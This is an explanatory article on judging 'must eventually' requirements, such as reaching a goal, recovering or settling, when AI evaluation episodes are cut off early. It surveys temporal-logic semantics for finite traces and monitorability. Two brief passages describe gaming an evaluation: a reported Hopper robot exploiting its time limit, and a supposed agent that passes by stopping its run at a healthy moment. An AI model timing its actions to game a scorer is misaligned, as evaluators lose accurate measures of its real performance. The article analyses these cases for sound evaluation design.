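# Judging "must eventually" requirements when AI evaluation episodes are cut off early

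## What it means for an episode to end before an obligation is met

An eventual obligation is a requirement that something happen at some later time, with no deadline. Many requirements on AI agents and robots have this form: a robot must reach its goal, an online service must recover after a fault, a controller must bring a machine into a stable state and keep it there. Evaluators, however, test agents in finite episodes. If an episode ends before the required event, the record shows that the agent has not met the obligation, but not that it never would have. Logicians, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have all worked on how to score such a record.

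*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Each agent is in charge of a live web application while a program injects about sixty faults per run and removes each one after four to twelve minutes. In one run, the agent Claude Code had to repair a service with a bad image tag, a label that points to the wrong software version. The correct remedy is to roll back to the previous version. The agent found the right service, tried two configuration changes that did nothing, submitted a patch that the benchmark's policy layer rejected, and ordered the rollback at minute 52. The program removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect, and the agent got no credit for a repair. In another run, on a different application, an agent ordered a rollback for the same type of fault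 at minute 65. The symptom check was healthy again by minute 70, the program removed the fault at minute 72, and the agent passed. If the program had removed the fault at minute 67, the same action might well have earned no credit.

If a step limit replaces the fault's removal, the problem becomes a general one. The episode reaches its limit while the service is still down. The agent may already have done the right thing, but the scorer must record a pass or a fail.

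### The end of a run and the end of a task

A trace is the recorded sequence of states or events in one run. The cut-off, or evaluation horizon, is the step, token or time limit at which the evaluator stops the run. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, and distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when it reaches a state that ends the task, typically success or failure. Truncation occurs when the evaluator stops an episode at a time limit, although it could have continued. By default, Gymnasium truncates episodes after a set number of steps. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate termination from truncation. The difference matters in training because many learning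 algorithms estimate how much reward is still to come. After termination that reward is zero, but after truncation the algorithm has to use an estimate of the last state's value.

Judging an obligation also depends on whether the run terminated or was truncated. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model every execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and they extend a terminating execution by repeating its final state forever. Under that convention, if a run terminates with the service down, the service stays down forever, and a requirement that it eventually recover is violated. A truncated run has no such built-in continuation, because it would have gone on to a next state that nobody recorded.

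The cut-off is also different from the length of the task, though the two are often equal. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) separates tasks that have a time limit by nature from tasks that don't, where the experimenter sets a limit only to give the agent more varied experience. In its toy example of a time-limited task, an agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can't leave and loses 1 point at every further step. If the task lasts T steps, the best plan is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump at the last one, but if T is only where the experimenter ends the episode, the same jump is a mistake because endless penalties follow it.

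Real benchmarks set several time limits at once. The main experiments of Tian and colleagues use four, none of which measures how long a repair takes. Each call to the agent gets 110 seconds, each fault has a window of four to twelve minutes, new faults arrive for 60 minutes, and 30 minutes of observation follow without new faults. The observation period is longer than any fault's window, so even a fault injected in the final minute gets its full window.

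### "Eventually" in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about sequences of states. It starts from facts that hold or fail in a single state, such as "healthy", joins them with the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, if-then), and adds operators that relate one step to later ones. On an infinite trace with steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, these work as follows:

- Next: X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
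- Until: φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step k ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including k.
- Eventually: F φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i or at some later step. It is short for "true U φ".
- Always: G φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i and at every later step. It is short for "not F not φ".

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is false if ψ never becomes true, even if φ holds forever. The formula φ W ψ is true whenever φ U ψ is, and also when φ holds forever.

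Every step of an infinite trace has a successor, but the last step of a finite trace has none. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues point out in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* that the next operator therefore needs two versions. At the last state, strong next (X φ) is false and weak next (N φ) is true, whatever φ is. An episode that is cut off early raises the same problem, because the trace has run out and the answer has to come from a convention.

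Three obligations cover most of what evaluators want to express with "eventually".

**Reach** is F g, where g stands for the goal: at some step the agent is in the goal state.

**Respond** is G(fault → F healthy): after every fault, however late in the run, the system becomes healthy again.

**Settle** is FG healthy: from some step on, the system is healthy for good.

The order of the letters in FG matters. Where "fault" just means "not healthy", respond amounts to GF healthy, because at a healthy step the condition "healthy now or later" is already true. GF healthy means that the system keeps returning to a healthy state, while FG healthy means that from some point on it stays in one. A service that crashes every night and recovers every morning, forever, satisfies respond but not settle. A service that settles has also responded to every fault. None of the formulas sets a deadline, so a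 recovery after a million steps is as good as one after two.

Evaluators of repair agents tend to care about something close to "settle". In a worked example by Tian and colleagues, an agent restarts a faulty service, and the symptom check passes, then fails again before the fault is removed. The agent gets no credit for that repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of service repair, includes metastable failures, in which an overload sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Its automatic check has to keep observing the system after these failures to tell recovery from relapse. Neither group can watch forever, so both test health only up to the end of some window.

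The names vary between authors. Alpern and Schneider class respond as a "leads-to" property. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, use "response" for GF φ and "persistence" for FG φ, and warn that both change their meaning on a finite trace. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, use "obligation properties" in an older technical sense, for a class of formulas that excludes respond and settle. An eventual obligation, in the everyday sense, is a requirement that something happen sometime.

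### What a finite trace can confirm or refute

A requirement of the opposite type is that the robot never hits a person, or G(not collision). This is a safety property, which Alpern and Schneider define as one where every infinite execution that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can extend into a satisfying execution. If a collision happens at step 40, the evaluator can stop there, because nothing later could change the result. No finite trace can confirm the requirement, though, because a collision could always come at the next step.

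Reach is the opposite case. Amjad and colleagues note that observation can stop as soon as the agent enters the goal state, because nothing later can change the fact that it was there. They call requirements with this feature guarantee properties. A finite trace cannot refute reach, however long it is, because the agent might still get to the goal on the next step.

Ending an episode earlier can hide a collision or an arrival at the goal. If the evaluator counts an unseen collision as a pass and an unseen arrival as a failure, lowering the cut-off to save money can therefore raise the agent's safety score and lower its success score.

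No finite trace can prove or disprove respond or settle, however late the cut-off. After the trace ends, the system could stay healthy forever, which would satisfy both requirements, or develop a permanent fault, which would violate both. Amjad and colleagues give essentially this argument for requests that a system must eventually acknowledge, a pattern with the same form as respond.

Alpern and Schneider call a requirement a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it, which means no finite trace can refute it. Reach, respond and settle are all liveness properties, and reach is the only one that a finite trace can confirm. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of infinite executions is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Keep the database intact until the migration is complete" is an until formula.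 Its safety part is that the database does not break before the migration completes, and its liveness part is that the migration does complete. A finite trace can refute the whole requirement if the database breaks first, or confirm it if the migration completes with the database intact throughout. The trace of an episode that is cut off before completion can refute the safety part but not the liveness part.

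The continuations in these definitions include all sequences of states, even ones the system could never produce. Under them, a robot on its back with a broken leg still has a continuation in which it stands up and walks to the goal. An open obligation therefore means only that the recorded states do not rule out success, regardless of how likely success is.

### A twelve-step example

One small trace is enough to show how scoring rules differ. A service runs for twelve steps, numbered 0 to 11, and "healthy" takes these values (1 for true, 0 for false):

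| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fault is present at every step where "healthy" is 0, so there is a two-step outage and a later one-step outage. The agent also has a goal, such as completing a data transfer, which it first reaches at step 5.

The evaluator may cut the run after 4, 7, 8 or 12 observed steps. Step numbering starts at 0, so after a cut at 7 steps, the last recorded step is step 6. Each cut is a truncation because the service would have kept running.

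| Observed steps | Last step on record | Healthy at that step | Unbroken healthy steps at the end | Goal state seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | no | 0 | no |
| 7 | 6 | yes | 3 | yes |
| 8 | 7 | no | 0 | yes |
| 12 | 11 | yes | 4 | yes |

The agent and the service behave identically in all four cases, which differ only in when the evaluator stopped looking. The cut after 8 steps includes one more step than the cut after 7, and the second outage happens in that step.

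### Two questions about one trace

When a scorer marks a truncated run "fail", this may mean either that the agent didn't meet the obligation within the run or that it wouldn't have met it had the run continued. People switch between these meanings without noticing because results tables use a single column for both.

Eisner and colleagues met the same confusion in hardware testing. They call a run like this a truncated path, meaning one that is finite but not necessarily complete. They observe that an engineer sometimes wants to require a simulation to run long enough to discharge every outstanding obligation. This suits a test designed to continue until it can confirm the correct output. At other times the engineer wants to excuse an unmet obligation if it "is the fault of the test", meaning that the test was too short. This suits a monitor that checks for protocol errors during somebody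 else's test and has no control over when the test stops. Eisner and colleagues also did not want engineers to weaken the requirement from p U q to p W q merely because they were running a simulation. The requirement should stay the same, and the rule for judging an unfinished run should be a separate choice. Several such rules exist, and they can give different results for the same run.

The answers to the two questions can differ in both directions. Claude Code rolled back late and did not repair the service in the time it had. Whether the repair would have worked with a few more minutes is unknown, though the other run with the same type of fault makes it plausible. In the opposite case, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to travel as far as possible within a fixed time and let it observe how much time remained. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw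 itself forward at the very end. This is an excellent strategy within the time limit, but the robot would generally have fallen over if the run had continued.

The same paper also describes an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps, but with a learning rule that treated the limit as an interruption, not as the end of the task. That agent learned to hop for at least a million steps. If a 200-step trace ends with a robot upright and moving forward, the robot could fall at step 201 or keep hopping for two hours.

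The same ambiguity affects summary statistics. Clark and colleagues stop an agent after 1,800 seconds and record 1,800 seconds as the repair time for any run that hits the limit, so that failures still count in the average. This is a reasonable way to measure what the agent achieved within the time limit, but 1,800 seconds is only a lower bound on how long the repair would have taken, and in some of those runs the agent might never have completed it.

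## Pass-or-fail rules for an unfinished trace

Most results tables record only two outcomes, so the scorer needs a rule that marks every trace as a pass or a fail, including traces the evaluator cut off. The simplest rule treats the recorded steps as the whole run. Logicians call this finite-trace semantics, or LTLf. A programmer who loops over a log to check whether the goal ever appears is already using this rule, perhaps without deliberately choosing it.

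### Truth on a finite trace

Take a trace with steps 0 to n, where n is the last recorded step. De Giacomo and Vardi keep the clauses of ordinary LTL and add one restriction, that no operator may look past step n. Facts and connectives work as before, and the two basic temporal operators become:

- Strong next: X φ is true at step i if i < n and φ is true at step i + 1.
- Until: φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step k with i ≤ k ≤ n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including k.

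F φ and G φ are defined from until as before, so at step i they cover only steps i to n. Weak next, N φ, is short for "not X not φ". *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) defines it equivalently as "this is the last step, or X φ". *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for computer-checked proofs about temporal logics, also has an equivalent definition. An infinite trace has no last step, so X and N mean the same thing on it.

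The two next operators also explain how requirements still open at the end of a trace are judged. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) point out in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that F φ amounts to "φ now, or X F φ", while G φ amounts to "φ now, and N G φ". An "eventually" that is still unmet at the last step therefore fails, because the strong next (X) is false there, while an "always" that has held so far passes, because the weak next (N) is true.

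Mixing up X and N produces formulas that are always true or always false on a finite trace, regardless of what happened in the run. Let h mean "healthy". On an infinite trace, G X h means that the service is healthy at every step after the first. On a finite trace it is always false, because G requires X h to hold at the last step, where X h is false, so a service that was healthy at all twelve recorded steps still fails. The opposite error is F N h, which on an infinite trace means that the service is healthy at some step after the first. On a finite trace it is always true, because F needs N h to hold at only one step and N h is true at the last, so a service that was down throughout passes. G N h and F X h keep the intended meanings.

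People who know the logic well make mistakes of this kind. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave written tests to two classes of students taking a course on self-programming agents, and to a group recruited at a research symposium on finite-trace logics. On the formula-writing tasks, 21% and 25% of the two classes' responses were wrong, as were 34% of the symposium group's, though many in that group answered under time pressure. No finite trace with a red light can satisfy the formula G(red → X(not red and X red)), because every red light needs another one two steps later and the trace eventually ends. But when participants were asked what this formula means on finite traces, seven responses described it as an ordinary blinking pattern, some of them adding a minimum length.

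### "Forever" shrinks to the last state

On an infinite trace, FG h (settle) and GF h (keep returning to health) are different requirements, and the service that crashes every night satisfies only GF h. On a finite trace the difference disappears. Both formulas are true exactly when h is true in the last state, and the proof takes only a few lines:

- Suppose GF h is true. Then F h is true at every step, including step n. The only step from n onwards is n itself, so h is true at n.
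- Suppose FG h is true. Then h is true at every step from some step k to n, so it is true at n.
- Suppose h is true at n. Then every step has a healthy step at or after it, namely n, which makes GF h true. G h is also true at step n, which makes FG h true.

De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "eventually" and "always" directly inside each other is pointless in LTLf. It is also misleading for an evaluator, because the formula still looks like it requires lasting stability. A scorer who checks "settle" this way only checks whether the system is healthy at the moment the episode happens to stop.

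Some reasonable tasks even become impossible. A patrol robot that must keep visiting both room A and room B has the requirement "GF A and GF B". On a finite trace, this requires the robot to be in both rooms in the last state. Every run fails, however well the robot patrols, because it can't be in two rooms at once.

Respond, G(fault → F healthy), can avoid the collapse, but only if "fault" is defined independently of "healthy". If "fault" just means "not healthy", respond is equivalent to GF healthy and also depends only on the last state. Suppose instead that a separate alarm log records faults, and that in the twelve-step example it recorded the outage at step 2 but missed the one at step 7. After a cut at 8 steps, respond passes because the only logged fault was followed by a healthy step at step 4, while settle fails because the service is down at step 7.

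The collapse can also mislead people in the other direction. Greenman and colleagues asked for an infinite-trace formula, if one exists, for "green is on in the final state". No such formula exists, because an infinite trace has no final state. Six student responses gave FG green, which correctly describes the last state of a finite trace but means something quite different on an infinite one.

### Three ways to decide a doubtful case

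LTLf was made for complete traces. Eisner and colleagues set out three rules for traces that were cut short, where the formula's value on the full run may be in doubt. When there is doubt, the scorer passes the formula under the **weak view** and fails it under the **strong view**. The **neutral view** is LTLf, which they describe as requiring the most that one can reasonably expect from a finite trace. Since a finite trace can confirm F p but never G q, the neutral view requires p at some recorded step for F p, but only q at every recorded step for G q.

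| Formula | Weak | Neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | always passes | passes if p is on record | passes if p is on record |
| G q | passes if q holds at every recorded step | passes if q holds at every recorded step | always fails |

A requirement to reach a goal therefore gets the same result under the neutral and strong views, and a requirement to avoid a collision gets the same result under the neutral and weak views.

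The exact definitions use the empty trace. To evaluate X φ, the scorer drops the first state and evaluates φ on the remainder, which is empty if the dropped state was the last one. Eisner and colleagues stipulate that every formula holds weakly on the empty trace and that none holds strongly, so the clauses for next and until no longer need to be restricted to recorded steps. F p holds weakly on any finite trace because the scorer may always pick the empty remainder as the place where p comes true. G q never holds strongly on a finite trace because the empty remainder is one of the places where q would have to hold.

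Negation swaps the weak and strong views. "Not φ" holds weakly if φ does not hold strongly, and it holds strongly if φ does not hold weakly. For example, the requirement that a robot never hits a person can be written as "not F collision". The weak view should pass a trace without a collision, since nothing has gone wrong. But "F collision" also holds weakly on that trace, because a collision might still happen. If the scorer evaluated "F collision" weakly and then reversed the result, the safe robot would fail. The scorer has to check instead whether "F collision" holds strongly, which requires a collision in the trace. There is none, so the requirement passes.

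On any non-empty trace, a formula that holds strongly also holds neutrally, and one that holds neutrally also holds weakly. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. A single fact has the same result under all three views on a non-empty trace. For operators that look ahead, the views can differ only on the empty remainder of the trace, where every formula holds weakly and none holds strongly. Negation reverses the order, but it also swaps the weak and strong views, which restores it. If "not φ" holds strongly, then φ does not hold weakly, so φ does not hold neutrally, and therefore "not φ" holds neutrally.

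Because of this ordering, only four combinations are possible, and each has a name in the Property Specification Language (PSL), an industrial standard for stating hardware requirements. A formula "holds strongly" if it passes under all three views, "holds but does not hold strongly" if it passes under only the neutral and weak views, is "pending" if it passes under the weak view alone, and "fails" if it passes under none. Eisner and Fisman's textbook *A Practical Introduction to PSL* lists these names.

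Eisner and colleagues also proved that a formula that holds weakly on a trace holds weakly on every shorter version of it, and that a formula that holds strongly on a trace holds strongly on every longer version. So when an evaluator lets the same runs continue for longer, the weak pass rate cannot rise and the strong pass rate cannot fall. Under the neutral view, the pass rate can move in either direction. On infinite traces, all three views agree with ordinary LTL. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (2023) relies on this agreement to use one weak semantics for runs that may or may not end.

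### What the weak and strong views give up

A formula and its negation can both hold under the weak view, and can both fail to hold under the strong view. Eisner and colleagues illustrate this with XXp on a trace of length one. The first X already leads to the empty remainder, so XXp holds weakly but not strongly. Negation swaps the two views, so the negation of XXp also holds weakly but not strongly.

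When an episode hits its limit before the agent reaches the goal, the agent passes both "eventually reaches the goal" and "never reaches the goal" under the weak rule, and fails both under the strong rule. A 100% weak pass rate for reaching the goal is therefore compatible with a 100% weak pass rate for never reaching it, and a reader who sees only one of these rates will probably take it for an achievement.

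Bauer and colleagues list "φ and not φ" as equivalent to falsehood under both views. This is correct on non-empty traces when φ is a single fact about the current state, but the XXp example shows that it is wrong in general. Anyone who simplifies formulas automatically before scoring them weakly should leave this rule out.

The weak view can also pass a requirement that no continuation could satisfy. For example, G(p → F(q and not q)) says that p must lead to something impossible, so once p has occurred, every continuation violates it. The formula still holds weakly, because the scorer assumes the "eventually" will be satisfied without checking whether it can be. The alternative is to check whether any continuation satisfies the whole formula, as three-valued verdicts do. Eisner and colleagues compare the two approaches for hardware resets, which cut off whatever the circuit was doing. Verifying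 a design against formulas with weak truncation is in principle no harder than verifying it against ordinary LTL, but when truncation depends on whether a real continuation exists, the memory required grows steeply as truncations nest.

A long specification assembled from many parts can accidentally contain a contradiction less obvious than "q and not q", and weak scoring on cut-off runs may never expose it.

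### Repeating the last state forever

Another way to get a verdict is to repeat the last state of any finite trace forever, as Alpern and Schneider do for terminating traces, and then apply ordinary LTL. Bauer and Haslum study this rule in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*. It is common in automated planning, where software searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal.

This suits planning because classical planners already assume that only the plan's own actions change the world. In one of Bauer and Haslum's examples, a bank of elevators must deliver every passenger, and they write the goal for each passenger as "FG served". Once the plan ends, no elevator moves, so a passenger who has arrived stays there, and the planner can determine the whole future from the last state.

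A practical advantage of the method over LTLf is that software can use the usual laws to rewrite a goal in a more convenient form. Any two formulas that are equivalent on all infinite traces remain equivalent under the method, because the repeated traces are infinite. Some of those laws do not hold under LTLf. For example, "not X p" and "X not p" are equivalent on infinite traces but differ at the last state of a finite one.

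Repeating the final state forever also makes some formulas equivalent that otherwise aren't, such as "FG p or FG q" and FG(p or q). On infinite traces, a system that alternates forever between p and q satisfies only the second, but a trace that ends by repeating one state can't alternate forever. The patrol robot fails here too, for the same reason.

Bauer and Haslum proved that, for formulas without a next operator, repeating the last state gives the same verdict as LTLf. This result covers reach, respond and settle, since none of them contains a next operator. When a neutral verdict on settle passes a service because it was healthy at the cut-off, this amounts to assuming that nothing about the service will ever change again. That assumption is true of a delivered elevator passenger in a planner's model, but it is a bold one to make about a web application with users.

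The methods can give different results when a formula uses the next operator, X. If a trace has a single state in which p is true, X p is true under repetition, because the copied state also has p, but false under LTLf, because there is no next state.

### When finite and infinite readings agree

Many tools for temporal logic assume infinite traces, so people pad finite traces to use them. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali examine a padding used in modelling business processes, where an artificial event called "end" repeats forever after the real trace and every other fact is false in the padding. They call a formula **insensitive to infiniteness** if, for every finite trace, it is true under LTLf exactly when it is true under ordinary LTL on the padded trace.

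They also give a test for insensitivity. Any LTLf formula has a translation that works correctly on padded traces. In the translation, F φ becomes F(φ and not end), G φ becomes G(φ or end), and the other operators change in similar ways. A formula is insensitive if it has the same value as its translation on every padded trace, which an ordinary LTL tool can check. Negations and conjunctions of insensitive formulas are also insensitive, so checking the parts is often enough.

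De Giacomo and colleagues ran the test on the standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes by constraints. All but one were insensitive. The exception, G(a ≡ X not b), was meant to require that task b never comes directly after task a. On a finite trace, it also forbids a from being the last task, because X not b is false there. Replacing X with N fixes this. They suggest that researchers could confuse the two readings for so long without noticing because the choice of reading made no difference for the formulas they used most.

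Reach passes the test because F g is one of the DECLARE patterns, but settle fails it. Every fact is false in the padding, so FG healthy is false on every padded trace, even if the service was healthy at every recorded step. If an engineer instead records outages with a fact called "down" and writes settle as FG(not down), the formula is true on every padded trace, even if the service was down at every recorded step. Both formulas express the same requirement, but the result depends on which fact the engineer chose to record.

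Respond depends in the same way on how "fault" is defined. If "fault" is a separate logged event, Respond is the DECLARE response pattern and is insensitive, because the padding contains no faults and so requires no new recovery. If "fault" means "not healthy", the padding counts as an endless outage and every trace fails.

So the choice of padding matters. De Giacomo and colleagues consider repeating the last state suitable when the facts describe the state of the world, and the "end" event more natural when the facts stand for actions. The log of an agent run usually has both states, such as health, and actions, such as a restart.

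A checker can be wrong if it applies methods for infinite traces to finite ones without adapting them. Tools for infinite traces typically translate a formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that accepts an infinite trace if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Some of the planning literature proposed running such a machine on a finite trace and checking whether it stops in an accepting state. De Giacomo and colleagues give a counterexample that can be pictured as a rally between two players, a and b. Player a hits at some point, every hit by a leads to a hit by b, every hit by b leads to a hit by a, and they never hit at the same time. Only an endless rally can satisfy this formula, because the last hit in a finite trace has no reply. The Büchi automaton can still reach an accepting state after a few hits, so a checker built on it would pass some finite rallies that violate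 the formula.

### The twelve-step run under each rule

In the running example, the service is healthy except at steps 2, 3 and 7, and the agent first reaches its goal at step 5. "Fault" means "not healthy", so respond and settle have the same results in every column.

| Observed steps | Reach: weak | Reach: neutral | Reach: strong | Respond and settle: weak | Respond and settle: neutral | Respond and settle: strong |
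|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 7 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 8 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 12 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The three views give different verdicts on reach at 4 steps, when the goal is not yet on record, and the same verdict from 5 steps on. Eisner and colleagues call the shortest prefix on which all three views agree the *definitive prefix*. For reach in this run, it consists of the six states from step 0 to step 5.

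No finite trace can prove or disprove respond or settle, so neither has a definitive prefix. Both pass under the weak rule even when the trace stops after 4 steps with the service down, and both fail under the strong rule even when it stops after 12 steps with four healthy steps in a row. Any agent and any service would get the same verdicts, so weak and strong scores on these two obligations carry no information about the system.

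The neutral verdicts do change, from fail to pass to fail to pass, because they match the health reading at the last step. Repeating the last state gives the same sequence, as Bauer and Haslum's result implies. Moving the cut from 7 steps to 8 turns a pass into a fail. The service is healthy at nine of the twelve steps, so an evaluator who picked one of the twelve possible cut-offs at random would pass it 75% of the time. That figure is the service's uptime during the run, which is worth knowing but doesn't show whether the service ever settles.

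The weak view is more informative for requirements with a safety part. For "keep the database intact until the migration is complete", the three views differ only if the evaluator stops the run before the database breaks or the migration completes, in which case the requirement passes under the weak view and fails under the other two. An agent that breaks the database before the migration completes fails under all three views, so the weak score separates careful agents from careless ones even on runs too short for any agent to finish the migration.

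### Runs that ended and runs that someone stopped

The neutral view is the right one for a run that really ended, because nothing came after the last state. If an agent announces that it has finished and closes its session without reaching the goal, "fail" accurately describes what happened.

Greenman and colleagues give an example in which the end of the trace matters. A philosopher has a bowl of ice cream, and whenever she wants to eat, she must do so before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(wants → F eats) under LTLf expresses this requirement exactly. On infinite traces, the same requirement needs an extra variable for "melted" and several more clauses. An episode limit can also serve as a deadline when it is a real feature of the task, such as a maintenance window that closes at a fixed time.

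When an agent submits its answer, its run ends, but the service it was repairing continues and is no longer observed. The neutral view therefore fits obligations about the agent, such as eventually filing a report, but fits obligations about the service much less well. An agent that can decide when to submit could also pass settle under the neutral view by waiting for a healthy moment and then stopping.

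When an evaluator stops a run, the choice between the strong and weak views depends on who was responsible for the run's length. Eisner and colleagues describe two kinds of hardware test. The strong view suits a test that runs until it can confirm the correct output, because its designer has no reason to excuse an open obligation. The weak view suits a monitor that has no control over when somebody else's test stops. They also describe the trade-off in terms of errors, with the weak view fitting a preference for false positives and the strong view a preference for false negatives.

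For reach requirements, both approaches are workable. The usual practice of marking an agent as failed when it hits the limit follows the strong view, and it is defensible if the limit was generous for the task. It is harder to defend if someone chose the limit to save money, because some of the failures are then due to the budget.

The strong view never passes respond, so an engineer who wants no fault left open at the end is asking for a neutral pass. If the evaluator extends each run until every obligation is discharged, every run that stops will pass, because the rule only stops a run when the verdict is "pass". The useful result of such a test is how long the run took to stop, or that it never did.

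Scoring each run under both the weak and strong rules avoids having to choose between them. If the two verdicts agree, observing the run for longer could not change the result. If they differ, the result depends on which rule is used. Over a set of runs, the strong and weak pass rates give lower and upper bounds on the pass rate.

Bauer and colleagues call a rule *impartial* if it never returns "true" or "false" while some continuation of the trace could still lead to a different result, and point out that no rule with only two verdicts can be impartial. Their example is X p, which requires p to hold in the next state, on a trace with one state. The next state may or may not satisfy p, but a two-valued rule has to return a verdict before that state is known.

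## Verdicts that allow "not yet known"

A scorer who must mark every cut-off run as a pass or a fail will sometimes report a result that the next step could overturn. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, avoid this by adding a third verdict. They leave LTL's formulas and their meaning on infinite traces unchanged. Their logic, LTL3, gives a formula φ one of three values on a finite trace:

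- **True**, if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies φ.
- **False**, if no infinite continuation satisfies φ.
- **Open**, if some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it.

Their example comes from C++, where a program sets up its static objects in no fixed order before its main function starts. A thread that starts too early may try to use a lock that doesn't exist yet. The requirement is therefore "not spawn U init", meaning that no thread starts until initialisation is complete. If a thread starts first, the verdict is false. If initialisation finishes first, it is true whatever happens later. Until one of these happens it is open, where a monitor with two verdicts would have to raise a false alarm or give a premature all-clear. (A monitor is a program that reads a trace step by step and reports a verdict.)

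The verdicts true and false are final in LTL3, because every continuation of a longer trace is also a continuation of the shorter one. They come at the first step that fixes the outcome.

In the twelve-step example, reach is open until the record includes step 5 and true from then on, so it is open at the cut after 4 steps and true at the other three. The stricter requirement that the service never goes down, G healthy, becomes false at step 2, so it is false at all four cuts. Respond and settle are open at all four.

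Any formula that passes under the strong view is true in LTL3, and any that fails under the weak view is false. The converse doesn't hold, because the weak and strong views depend on how the formula is written. Bauer and colleagues compare Gp, G(p or X false) and G(p or F false). Since "false" can never hold, all three mean the same on infinite traces. Suppose p holds at the first step and fails at the second. LTL3 returns false for all three at the second step. Under the weak view, the first formula fails at the second step, the second fails one step later, and the third never fails.

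### Why respond can never receive a final verdict

Take the general form of respond, G(r → F a), where r is a request and a is its acknowledgement. Let u be any finite trace. There are two ways to continue it:

- Let a hold at every later step. Every request, in u or after it, then has an acknowledgement at the same step or later, so the formula is satisfied and the verdict on u cannot be false.
- Let r hold and a fail at every later step. The first of these new requests never gets an acknowledgement, so the formula is violated and the verdict on u cannot be true.

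The verdict on u is therefore open. The proof assumes nothing about u, so it applies to every finite trace, however long, and raising the step limit cannot change the verdict. Settle is also always open, since any trace can continue with permanent health or with a permanent fault.

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *Adventures in Monitorability*, use "every request is eventually followed by an answer" as their opening example of a specification that finite observation can't decide. Such specifications are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a public collection of specifications of concurrent and reactive systems. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state whose output was always "open". (A later passage in the same paper gives the number as 44.)

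### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A good prefix of a requirement is a finite trace on which the verdict is true, and a bad prefix is one on which it is false. Bauer and colleagues add a third kind, the *ugly* prefix, which has no finite continuation that is good or bad, so the verdict will stay open. The monitor can stop when it reaches any of the three, since its output will never change.

Many traces are none of these. If the requirement is p U q and p has held for three steps without q, the verdict is open. A step with q would make the trace good, and a step with neither p nor q would make it bad. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) completes the classification by adding positive, negative and neutral prefixes. A positive prefix can still become good but never bad, a negative one can become bad but never good, and a neutral one can become either.

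These distinctions matter to an evaluator, because open verdicts have different causes:

| Requirement | Trace so far | Kind of prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | goal not yet reached | positive |
| Never hit a person | no collision yet | negative |
| Keep the database intact until the migration is complete | intact, migration still running | neutral |
| Respond, settle | anything | ugly |

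More steps may produce a final verdict in the first three rows. In the last row, they can't.

### What "monitorable" means

Researchers call a requirement monitorable if observation can lead to a final verdict on it, but they disagree about how often this has to be possible. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) trace much of the confusion to a definition by Pnueli and Zaks. That definition covers only monitorability after a particular finite trace, and it is met if some finite continuation of that trace gives a final verdict. To define monitorability for a requirement as a whole, some later authors required this condition to hold for every finite trace, and others for at least one. The first reading is more common, but Aceto and colleagues think the second is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended.

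Amjad and colleagues arrange these and other definitions in a hierarchy. The table is ordered from strict to lenient, and each example fails the definition in the row above it.

| Definition | What it guarantees on infinite runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monitorability | every run gets a final verdict after finitely many steps | X p |
| Safety or guarantee property | every violating run gets one, or every satisfying run does | F g |
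| No ugly prefixes | from any point, some continuation leads to one | G(not collision) and F g |
| Weak monitorability | at least one finite trace gets one | X p or GF p |
| Not monitorable in any of these senses | nothing | respond, settle |

The second state determines whether X p holds. The reachability property F g isn't strongly monitorable because the verdict stays "not yet known" forever on a run that never reaches the goal.

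The third example, a natural specification for a delivery robot, combines reaching the goal with never hitting a person. No finite trace can show that it holds, because a collision could always come later. Violations in which the robot drives safely forever without arriving also go undetected. A collision would still refute the requirement at any point, so it has no ugly prefixes. If an evaluator scores the combined formula in LTL3, a robot that hits somebody gets "false", and one that reaches its goal safely gets "open" rather than "true". Scoring the two requirements separately would at least record that the robot arrived.

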